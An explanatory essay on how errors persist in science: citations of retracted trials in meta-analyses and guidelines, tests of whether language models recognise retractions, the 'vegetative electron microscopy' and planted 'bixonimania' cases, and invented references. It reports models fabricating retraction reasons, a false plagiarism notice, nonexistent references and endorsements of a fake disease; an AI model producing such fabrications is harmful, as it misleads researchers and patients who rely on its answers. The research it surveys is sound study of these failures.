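Demanding more evidence may not help, because if the average published result pushes belief in the wrong direction, more results will push it further. In some versions of the model, a stricter standard made false claims more likely to become accepted. The problem worsens if researchers try several analyses and report only the one that succeeds. When tests produce false positives 25% of the time but readers believe the rate is 5%, some false claims can become accepted even if every result is published.

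Real science has some protection that the basic model lacks. Once most people believe a claim, a negative result is more surprising and may be easier to publish. When Nissen and colleagues added this effect to the model, far fewer false claims became accepted. Researchers may also abandon a doubtful claim without settling it, or notice that an accepted one conflicts with other facts.

But publishing a result is not enough if nobody then cites it. A reader who finds experiments through the reference lists of reviews would be hardly more likely to see the six contrary papers on myositis than if they had never been published.

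### How rarely citations contradict

Nicholson, Uppala and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the quality of scientific references in Wikipedia*, used software to classify about 88 million citations to 841,821 scientific articles referenced on Wikipedia. Only 0.36% of the citations offered contradicting evidence and 2.95% offered supporting evidence. The other 96.7% merely mentioned the article. About 40% of the articles had citations but none that offered evidence for or against them, and another 18% had no citations.

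All the researchers had financial ties to scite, the company that makes the software. In the company's own tests, 85% of the citations that the software labelled as contradicting really were, but the researchers don't say how many contradictions it misses. A low rate is also partly to be expected, because many claims are true and many citations only credit a method. The most cited article in the set, for example, describes a solution that laboratories use to analyse proteins. Still, a paper with 100 citations may not have been tested since it appeared.

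Formal criticism is also rare. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* reports that only 39 of 2,066 research articles (1.9%) had a link to a published critique. When authors do express disagreement with a paper, it seems to have little effect on how often the paper is later cited. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* compared such papers with others that had the same number of citations, and found little difference in their citations the following year.

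Authors do criticize an error when it is notorious enough. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* examined 1,153 works that cited Andrew Wakefield's retracted article linking vaccination to autism, and found that 72.7% cited it negatively.

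## Why do withdrawn papers go on being used?

When a journal retracts a paper, the editors publish a notice and usually add "retracted" to the title on the journal's website, but the text normally stays available. The Retraction Watch database collects these notices. Crossref, which keeps publication records for scholarly publishers, distributes the database, so anyone who doubts a paper can look it up.

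A retraction notice applies to one paper and does not change the articles that cite that paper, the averages that include its data, or the medical advice that draws on those averages. Copies that people downloaded earlier carry no warning. Most retracted papers are less notorious than Wakefield's, and someone who read one before its retraction has no particular reason to look at it again.

### Citations after a retraction

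Retractions tend to reduce new citations without stopping them, and most of the later citations are positive, according to the research that Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* A sample in Gracia (2026), *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, gives a rough idea of scale. Of 400 papers drawn at random from those that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, a citation index held 397, and 212 of these (53%) had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The median number of such citations was one, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210.

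Papers that cite retracted work are seldom retracted themselves. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) examined about 10.5 million biomedical papers. Journals later retracted 0.27% of those that cited one retracted paper, nearly eight times the 0.035% rate for those that cited none. Most of the citing papers still in place probably belong there, because a citation may be a passing mention. The higher retraction rate doesn't prove that errors spread from one paper to the next, since authors who produce bad papers may cite each other.

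A retracted finding can still be true. Thelwall and colleagues list plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, fraud and honest mistakes as the main reasons for retraction, and only fraud and mistakes directly undermine the evidence. If a journal retracts a paper because it had already been published elsewhere, the result has as much support as before. Readers therefore have to read the retraction notice to find out why they should stop relying on the paper.

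### From retracted trials to medical guidelines

Medicine is a good field for measuring a retracted paper's lasting influence, because doctors combine trials by explicit calculation. A systematic review collects the studies on a question. A meta-analysis, usually part of such a review, averages their numerical results, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Committees that write medical guidelines use both.

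In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, the first study of the VITALITY project, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) followed 1,330 randomised trials that journals had retracted by November 2024. They searched 82,398 citations of these trials for reviews that had used the trials' data. They found that 847 systematic reviews had included 312 of the trials (23.5%) in meta-analyses.

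These reviews contained 4,095 meta-analyses that compared two treatments and included a retracted trial. The team could reproduce the published results of 3,902. They then removed the retracted trials, repeated each calculation with the original method, and compared the results. The percentages below are adjusted because one trial or review can account for several meta-analyses.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses | 95% confidence interval |
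|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% | 6.8–10.1% |
| Statistical significance gained or lost | 16.0% | 14.2–17.9% |
| Either of these | 20.6% | 18.5–22.8% |
| Both of these | 3.9% | 2.5–5.2% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% | 13.5–17.9% |

A reversal of direction means an average that once favoured one treatment now favours the other. Statistical significance is the conventional test of whether a difference is larger than chance alone would easily produce. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial, so nothing remained to average.

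Small meta-analyses are the most vulnerable because each trial has more weight in the average. Suppose three sound trials each find that a drug lengthens an illness by 0.2 days, and a fraudulent trial of equal weight finds that it shortens the illness by 2 days. The average is (2 − 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.35 days in the drug's favour, which is the wrong direction. With 19 sound trials, the average is (2 − 19 × 0.2)/20 = −0.09 days, correctly against the drug. In the VITALITY data, the odds of a reversal were 2.6 times as high for a meta-analysis of 10 studies as for one of 20 or more. Results about harms reversed more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%). Side effects are usually rarer than benefits, and fewer trials report them.

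Xu and colleagues used a stricter standard to trace the errors into guidelines. They selected 218 meta-analyses, from 68 reviews, in which the result had reversed direction and also changed in significance, or had been significant in opposite directions before and after. They then searched for guidelines that summarised evidence from those reviews and found 157 documents in English, including 89 full clinical guidelines and 42 consensus statements. National or international medical associations had written most of the 157.

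One of the 68 reviews, from 2006, compared drugs for nausea after surgery. In its 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron, the risk of nausea was 36% higher with droperidol. After the researchers removed the retracted trials, three were left, and they showed no clear difference between the drugs. The review had also found no clear increase in dizziness with droperidol compared with a placebo, based on eight trials, all of which journals have since retracted. A 2014 guideline that used the review described the safety of such drugs as "well established".

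### How many guidelines are wrong?

The figure of 157 counts documents that drew on a distorted review, and some of them may contain perfectly good advice. He, Zhai and Zhang (2025) made this point in *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, a letter responding to the study. They noted that about four in five recalculated results kept both their direction and their significance. They added that guideline committees also consider how certain the evidence is, what else is known and what patients want, so one bad result may have no influence on a recommendation. (The letter puts all 1,330 trials in the 847 reviews, but the correct number is 312.)

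In an example from the VITALITY paper that supports them, the 2014 guideline on nausea cited the review but did not use its distorted comparison of droperidol and granisetron. In another case the link between review and guideline is closer. A 2014 review of two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, found no clear difference in the number of mature egg follicles. Without one retracted trial, the remaining three showed slightly more follicles with letrozole. A 2019 Canadian guideline advised against offering drugs of letrozole's type on their own, on the ground that they had no benefit over clomiphene. But a small difference in follicles may not change a couple's chances of having a baby. He, Zhai and Zhang suggest that future counts should give more weight to outcomes such as death or serious illness.

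Multiplying the averages that Xu and colleagues report could mislead. They write that a retracted trial affects about three reviews and that each review affects about three guidelines, which seems to imply nine guidelines per retracted trial. But the first average covers only the 312 trials that reached a meta-analysis, not the 1,018 that didn't, and the second covers only the 68 most distorted reviews. Nobody searched for guidelines based on the other 779 reviews.

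Other features of the study make its totals too low. It left out guidelines in other languages, guidelines that cited a retracted trial directly, and research other than randomised trials. A false result can also persuade scientists to run further trials of a useless treatment, and recalculating the averages would not reveal this. Retracted trials demonstrably alter a minority of medical averages, and those averages reach the committees that advise doctors. No one knows how often the advice itself changed for the worse or how many patients it harmed.

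### Why the reviews stay uncorrected

Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. Except for some reviews that were already in press, their authors could have found the notice by checking a database before publication. The other 523 appeared before any of their trials had been retracted. The median time from a trial's publication to its retraction was 21 months, and a quarter of the trials took more than seven years. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that, even after someone complains, journals take 22 months to publish the first correction.

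A check at the time of writing therefore can't protect most reviews. Somebody has to return to them later, and no one has a clear duty to do so. The journal that retracts a trial may not have published the reviews that used it. The reviewers have moved on, and readers see no retraction notice on the review itself. Most of the reviews in the VITALITY study had no correction. In 2022, Kataoka and colleagues had already reported finding reviews and guidelines that cited retracted trials and were not corrected.

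Some services now alert researchers when a journal retracts a paper they have cited. Checklists can also help reviewers judge whether a trial is trustworthy before any journal acts, which would catch some cases that a database check misses. Xu and colleagues recommend both, as well as updating reviews whenever a journal retracts a trial.

### What models know about retractions

Many people now ask a language model about research instead of reading reviews. A model that answers only from its training can identify a retraction only if it learned about it then, while a model that first searches the web or a database can find the notice when the question is asked.

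Thelwall and colleagues tested a model answering from its training data. They chose 217 papers that had received a lot of attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, formal expressions of concern or public criticism. In September 2024 the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times per paper to rate the research on the UK's official four-point quality scale. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers had an average rating between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading").

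The model's age does not explain this result, because only eight of the papers first drew serious criticism after its training data ended. But the prompt asked about quality and didn't mention retraction, so the model's answers may have left out relevant information it had. The researchers also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts. The model gave those two papers average ratings of 1.01 and 1.13, close to the bottom of the scale, so it could apparently use a retraction notice when given one.

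In a second experiment, the researchers extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly favourable, and 12 claims received a clear yes every time. Some of these claims may be correct despite the retraction, but one, which named the earliest known species of cheetah from a single fossil, was certainly false. The fossil was a forgery, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. The answers were more cautious on prominent health questions. For three claims on COVID-19, all ten answers expressed doubt, perhaps because the model's training data contained so much discussion of them.

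Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, later asked three models directly whether 161 of the same prominent papers had been retracted. All 161 had been, before October 2023. Anyone can download the three models and run them offline. From the title and abstract, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the papers (18%) as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). These papers should have been the easiest to identify, since their retractions were the most widely publicised.

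The models' answers did reflect some real information about retractions. All three recognised the same 14 papers, whereas independent guesses at those rates would have produced fewer than one such agreement. The models also rarely labelled a sound paper as retracted. When Thelwall gave them titles and abstracts from a set of 34,070 papers that journals had not retracted, 28 answers wrongly called a paper retracted and 48,803 were correct.

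These rates make a "yes" far more informative than a "no". On average the models answered yes for 15.1% of the retracted papers and 0.057% of the others, so a yes multiplies the odds that a paper is retracted by about 260 (0.151/0.00057). A no multiplies them by 0.85 (0.849/0.999). If one paper in 100 on a reading list is retracted, a no lowers the chance that a given paper is retracted only from 1% to 0.85%.

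Even when the models correctly answered that a paper had been retracted, they usually gave a wrong explanation. They invented reasons, journal names and volume numbers, and for one sound mathematics paper a model wrote a complete retraction notice that accused its authors of plagiarism. Many of the mistaken "no" answers were based on the abstract not mentioning a retraction, so the models had apparently searched the prompt instead of drawing on anything they had learned.

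### Why a later notice does not reach what a model has learned

A journal can attach a notice to a paper's web page, but a trained model has no separate page for each paper. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly in response to each passage of text, and the claim about green coffee may appear in the original paper, later studies that cite it, news reports and advertisements. All of these can make the model more likely to repeat the claim. The notice is one more passage, often a short one that gives the paper's title and the journal's reasons without restating the finding. Training on it may strengthen the association between that title and the word "retracted" without weakening the one between green coffee and weight loss, because the weights hold no record of which texts the claim came from. If the journal publishes the notice after the training data was collected, the model learns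 nothing from it.

Researchers do not know exactly how information about retractions gets lost. Thelwall suggests that models do not retain most of it, or store it in a way that a title and abstract seldom retrieve. Labenbacher, an anaesthetist in Graz, tested chatbots with colleagues. They argue that developers cannot remove retracted information from a trained model and should check its answers afterwards instead.

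The retraction notice is often missing from the training data as well. Gracia searched for the titles of 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that about 12,200 were in it. An AI model checked a sample and found that for 79% of the papers in it, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. All the papers dated from before the end of 2022. Gracia is a co-founder of a company that develops related tools. The study does not show that any model's wrong answers came from this collection.

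Another of Gracia's experiments suggests how much labels can help. Five models were given the original and corrected passages for each of 59 corrections to mistakes in European Union laws, and had to choose the passage that applied. Without labels, they chose the correction 53% of the time, close to chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly at least 99% of the time, and the smallest model did so 65% of the time. The task was easy because the label nearly gives the answer away, and nobody has shown that labels in training data would work as well as labels in the prompt. Still, the result suggests that large models fail mainly because they lack information about a text's status, which a search tool can look up.

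### Tools that can look a paper up

Chatbots and research assistants that search for sources could check every paper against a retraction database. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, ten of them among the most cited and five recently retracted. For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. A tool passed only if it handled all five questions correctly. Calling a paper "controversial" did not count as reporting its retraction.

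ChatGPT 5 passed the test for eight of the 15 papers, Claude for seven, and ChatGPT 4 and Gemini for six each. The three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not pass for any. They also recommended retracted papers without a warning more often than most of the general chatbots. SciSpace did so in its overviews for eight of the 15, compared with two for Microsoft Copilot. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research tools rely on databases that their makers seldom update, but they could not determine whether a given failure came from the search or from how the model used the results. With 15 papers, the ranking of the better chatbots could easily be due to chance.

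A chatbot may also flag valid papers as retracted. Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which ones journals had retracted, as a careful author might before submitting a manuscript. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else in the Retraction Watch database, 50 of his papers that remain valid, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the chatbots on average found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and 4.5% of the other people's papers.

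The chatbots seem to have relied partly on Boldt's reputation, so a flag on one of his papers multiplied the odds of a retraction by less than 0.5/0.18, or about 2.8. The figure calculated from Thelwall's ordinary papers was 260. When the team repeated the test on seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had changed to advice such as "worth double-checking", which means the author still has to do the checking.

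Using a retracted paper does less damage if the answer discloses its status. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took a conclusion from each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached it. ChatGPT-4o drew on a retracted paper in 74 answers and disclosed the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the paper gives both figures). Grok 3 drew on one in 69 answers and disclosed the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. None of the three described any of 20 valid papers as retracted.

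*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that takes disclosure into account, for AI systems that carry out research:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ (all citations used as support).

A report with 40 supporting citations would score 0.95 if two of them cited retracted papers without a warning. Since most papers are never retracted, a system that never checks for retractions would also score close to 1 on most topics. The score becomes useful on topics with many retractions.

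Some search tools already do better than the averages suggest. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay tried eight academic search tools on one well-known retracted paper. The tools found and summarised the paper, and several flagged the retraction, including one mode of the research assistant Elicit and the "deep research" modes of general chatbots, which read many web pages before answering. However, a famous retraction is easy to find on the web, and Tay points out that a user can also upload a PDF saved before the retraction.

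The larger tests all used models from 2024 and 2025. Models have improved a lot since then and search the web more often, so the failure rates are probably out of date, but the problem has not disappeared. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal described asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste. ChatGPT recommended a paper as "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. This was a single exchange, so it can't show how common such answers are.

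Even a tool that checked every source perfectly would miss the problem Xu and colleagues measured. They excluded retracted reviews, so a database search for any of the 847 reviews would have found nothing wrong. The tool would have to check the trials inside each review and work out whether the review's conclusion depended on them. To do this, the VITALITY study needed 60 trained student volunteers to extract the data and three specialists to repeat the calculations. Software can withdraw a conclusion automatically if it has stored the reasons for it, but a reference list records only that one paper cites another.

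## How do errors in published text enter language models and return to print?

Citogenesis requires somebody to copy a false statement from Wikipedia and print it elsewhere. A language model can now do the copying. It may have learned the statement in training or found it through a web search. If a scientist then puts the model's answer into a paper, the paper looks like a new source. Researchers have traced two errors along much of this path, one that began by accident and one that a scientist planted.

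### Vegetative electron microscopy

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase, unlike "scanning electron microscopy", which is a standard technique for imaging very small things. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the meaningless phrase, according to *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025).

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen twice. In a 1959 article in *Bacteriological Reviews*, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that reads straight across the page joins them. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested this origin, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Snoswell and colleagues found the error in digitised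 copies of two papers from the 1950s. They also noticed that the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, probably because of mistranslation.

To find out when models learned the phrase, the researchers gave them passages from the 1950s papers and let them continue the text. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so a model trained on the garbled page should tend to reproduce the phrase. BERT and GPT-2, released in 2018 and 2019, continued with something else. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", and so did later models up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

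Snoswell and colleagues then compared what developers had disclosed about each model's training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. They could identify this source only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*. The comparison isn't conclusive, because GPT-3 is also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models can reproduce more of the rare passages they trained on. Size may therefore explain part of the difference.

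The evidence that models then put the phrase back into print is weaker. In the tests, a model continued a garbled passage from the 1950s with the garbled phrase. A scientist who asks for help with a methods section would not paste in that passage, and the tests don't show what the model would write for her. The phrase became more frequent in the 2020s, as one would expect if models were spreading it. But most of the papers Magazinov found had authors from Iran, where the mistranslation would also occur. One of them matched a Telegram advertisement that offered authorship for sale, so some of the papers may come from a business that reuses its own text. When the publisher MDPI corrected another, it changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy", which fits the explanation that a translator misread a dot.

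A publisher, Elsevier, also defended the phrase after it appeared in one of its journals, in a February 2024 paper on cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup. Elsevier told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief was content with the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov replied that this would make bacterial cellulose a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction. If the editor's explanation had stood, later authors could have cited it as the definition of a technique that nobody had used.

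The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date. Newer models could also learn from news reports about the mistake, though a developer who filtered out every page containing the phrase would remove those reports too. The Problematic Paper Screener, an automated tool, now searches 130 million articles for the phrase every week. That protects only against this one error, which somebody noticed because it is absurd. Testing successive models has the same limit, since researchers have to know which phrase to look for.

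### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to show her students where chatbots get their information. In the spring of 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about bixonimania, a pink discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens.

The team made the preprints easy to recognise as fakes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) calls its 92% accuracy "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up" and thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on board the USS Enterprise. *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q and Z, although the standard scale runs from I to VI.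 The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. The listed funder was the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that some of the questions named the disease and others only described discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

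Bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, that November. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients at an Indian hospital who had dark circles around their eyes, a real condition. In their discussion they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of this condition, wrote that research on the mechanism was under way, and cited the second preprint. Neither the reviewers nor the editors objected, although the reference list prints the preprint's full title, which ends with the words "an RCT with an r-BS design".

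The paper does not indicate how its authors found the preprint. If a chatbot recommended it, a false claim went from print through a model and back into print. If they found it with an ordinary search, no model was involved in that step, and this is a case of citing without reading, a practice much older than chatbots.

The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after 16 months. In *Retraction* (2026), the editor-in-chief says that three of the paper's references were irrelevant, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and that this undermined confidence in the whole work. The authors disagree with the decision. The preprint stayed online until 10 April, three days after *Nature* described the experiment. The server then replaced it with a notice headed *Withdrawn*, which gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason.

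Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that once the *Cureus* paper had mentioned bixonimania by name in a peer-reviewed journal, the chatbots ranked it higher and were more inclined to treat it as real as a result. This is plausible, and a new footnote has a similar effect on a doubtful sentence in Wikipedia. But this is her impression, and she gave no counts of answers from before and after the citation. The companies were also replacing their models during the same months, which could have changed the answers too.

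### Training or search?

Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment around training data, particularly Common Crawl, though she also mentions that chatbots now read the web in real time. The earliest answers probably came from web search, because the first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and chatbots were describing the disease in April. Developers normally stop collecting training data months before they release a model, so the models could hardly have learned a word only a few weeks old.

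Some answers may have depended on neither route. A model that has never processed text containing the word "bixonimania" can still produce a polite reply to a question about it, and Copilot's remark is vague enough to be such a reply. Gemini's answer is less likely to be one because it specifically mentions blue light, unless the question had already done so. The most informative answers are those in which the user described only symptoms and the chatbot supplied the name, because it is very unlikely to have made up the same word by chance.

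Later answers could have come from training, search or both. Several chatbots began giving corrected answers soon after the *Nature* article, which again suggests that they were using web search. To separate the two routes, a researcher could ask the same model the same question with web search on and off, and include a model whose training data ended before March 2024 for comparison.

### References to papers that do not exist

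Unlike the bixonimania preprint, some papers that language models cite do not exist. The models invent plausible titles and authors for them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes a test in which researchers asked 13 models for references in 40 fields. Between 14% and 95% of the references were invented, depending on the model. The rate is far lower in published papers because authors can check a model's suggestions before using them.

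Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured that rate in 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, dated 2020 to 2025. They looked up each title in two large scholarly indexes and found a match for 95.1%. Many of the others were news stories, websites, or titles that the software had cut off in the wrong place. After they removed or repaired these, 1.54% still had no match. They then found some of the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

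An unmatched reference may be real but obscure, so the researchers did not label individual references as invented. They measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen from its level before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to language models. The table gives their estimates of this increase for August 2025.

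| Collection | Share of references | Number in the month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming that the trends continued until December, the researchers estimated 146,932 non-existent references for 2025. This is not a count of confirmed fakes, and nearly two-thirds of the monthly total is based on a 10% sample of PubMed Central. The researchers consider the estimate a lower bound because their method allows for misspelt titles and doesn't count real titles with false details. But anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise the estimate. Separate evidence from arXiv supports the link to language models, as papers there that show more signs of AI-assisted writing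 have more unmatched references.

Counts of individual fakes are much lower. In a *Lancet* study described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references that carried a standard identifier and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 biomedical papers. In 2025, one paper in 458 had at least one fabricated reference. At about 51 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central would mean one non-existent reference for every seven papers. Part of the gap must come from the methods, since an invented reference may have no identifier to check, but the two studies differ so much that the true number is quite uncertain.

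Invented references are clearly becoming more common. In the *Lancet* study, the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of papers in one year at three conferences on language technology, a field whose researchers presumably know that models can invent references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of one computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

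Reviewers and editors remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimated that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained. They also found that most of the affected papers have a few invented references among many real ones. A reviewer who looks up two or three at random will therefore usually find nothing wrong.

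Software can already check that every reference exists, and doing so would remove these errors. It would not have stopped the *Cureus* paper, because the preprint on bixonimania existed. Zhao and colleagues believe that real papers cited for claims they do not contain are more common than invented ones and harder to detect.

### Do invented references spread?

A reference that appears once does limited harm. It hardens if other authors copy it or later models learn it.

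*GhostCite* (2026) found the same erroneous title in 16 different papers and suggests that authors had copied from one another's reference lists. Simkin and Roychowdhury drew the same conclusion from repeated misprints, but the inference is less secure now because two authors who ask the same model the same question may get the same invented title without copying each other.

Invented references have also begun to appear in the tools people use to check references. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. An author who looks up an invented reference may find such an entry and take it as confirmation. The audit has a related weakness, because it accepts a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited a work with the same title. It would therefore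 miss the invented references that authors had copied most often.

The claim that printed errors return to language models through training is an inference. Zhao and colleagues argue that future models will learn today's invented references, because developers often train on the same open-access papers, but they did not measure this. The persistence of "vegetative electron microscopy" in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 does not establish it either, since those models could have learned the phrase from the old scans. Researchers could adapt the test that dated the phrase, taking invented references that first appeared in print in 2024 and checking whether models trained afterwards produce them more often than models trained before. Errors may also pass from model to model without reaching print, because developers train new models partly on text from older ones.

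Language models can reinforce existing citation habits even when the references they suggest are real. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises a 2025 test in which GPT-4o suggested references for 10,000 papers. About 90% of the suggested references that existed were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field. An author who uses these suggestions adds citations to papers that are already heavily cited, whether or not they contain the best evidence.

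### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia that the AI company xAI launched in October 2025, publishes a language model's text without a human author. xAI's model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and chooses the sources. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit.

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 Grokipedia articles with the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects and sorted nearly 600,000 citations by type. Grokipedia relied proportionally less on academic work and journalism, and more on think tanks, campaigning organisations and user-generated content such as social media posts, forum comments and personal blogs. These categories describe who published a source, not whether it is right. The study used subjects with the most-revised Wikipedia articles, where editors have probably given the sources unusual attention, so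 the contrast may be different for obscure subjects.

An earlier study by Triedman and Mantzarlis, which Mehdizadeh and colleagues summarise, found that Grokipedia cited more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable". It also found more academic and government websites among the 100 that Grokipedia cited most, which seems to conflict with the newer result. The two studies measured different things, since one classified popular websites and the other classified every citation. Grok also keeps rewriting Grokipedia, so its citations can change between studies.

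Mohammadi and Yasseri found that about a third of Grokipedia's articles closely resembled their Wikipedia counterparts. A reader who compares one of these articles with Wikipedia's and finds that they agree has probably read the same source twice. The other two-thirds were substantially rewritten and were longer, with fewer references per word.

All these studies examine what Grokipedia cites, so they don't show how often chatbots cite Grokipedia. A chatbot that searches the web could retrieve Grokipedia's articles like any other page. There is some evidence that Grokipedia affects Wikipedia. Leung and Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart afterwards received more views and more human edits. Editing increased more where the two articles differed more. Editors may have been importing Grokipedia's claims or defending their own article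 against them, and we can't tell which from the number of edits.

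## What happens when an agent reads back its own mistaken notes?

An agent with a memory store can feed an error back to itself, whereas an error in print needs a chain of writers, editors and programs to return to where it started. The agent retrieves a few records, uses them to work out an answer, and stores the answer as a new record, which it may retrieve for a later task. If one of the original records was wrong and the agent repeated the error, the store now holds two wrong records, and the agent is more likely to retrieve the mistake again.

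The same loop can also dilute a mistake, because each correct answer the agent stores reduces the share of its records that are wrong. Whether an error spreads or fades depends on how often the agent retrieves it and how often the agent then repeats it. One group of researchers has measured the effect on agents with realistic jobs, and another has simplified the loop enough to calculate when errors grow.

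### Agents that imitate their past work

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied three agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans the path of a self-driving car, and CIC-IoT Agent examines traffic from internet-connected devices for 34 types of attack. Each agent stores its tasks together with what it did. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves one to four similar old ones and uses them as worked examples.

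When a new task strongly resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output often resembled the stored output too. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience following", and it is much of why memory helps. An agent that has written working code for a question about one drug can adapt it for another. But if the old code wrongly counted cancelled prescriptions, the new code will probably count them too, and the agent will then store that code as another example.

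To measure how much stored mistakes hurt performance, the researchers compared AgentDriver with a second version that retrieved the same past tasks, but with the correct path in place of whatever AgentDriver had done. AgentDriver did worse from the start. The gap kept widening when it stored everything it did, as one would expect if new mistakes were building on old ones, and it also widened when an automatic check chose what to store. With a strict check based on human evaluation, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks AgentDriver overtook the second version, which was possible because the "correct" paths were not ideal either. In a separate test, noise in AgentDriver's starting records made its performance fall rapidly within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new.

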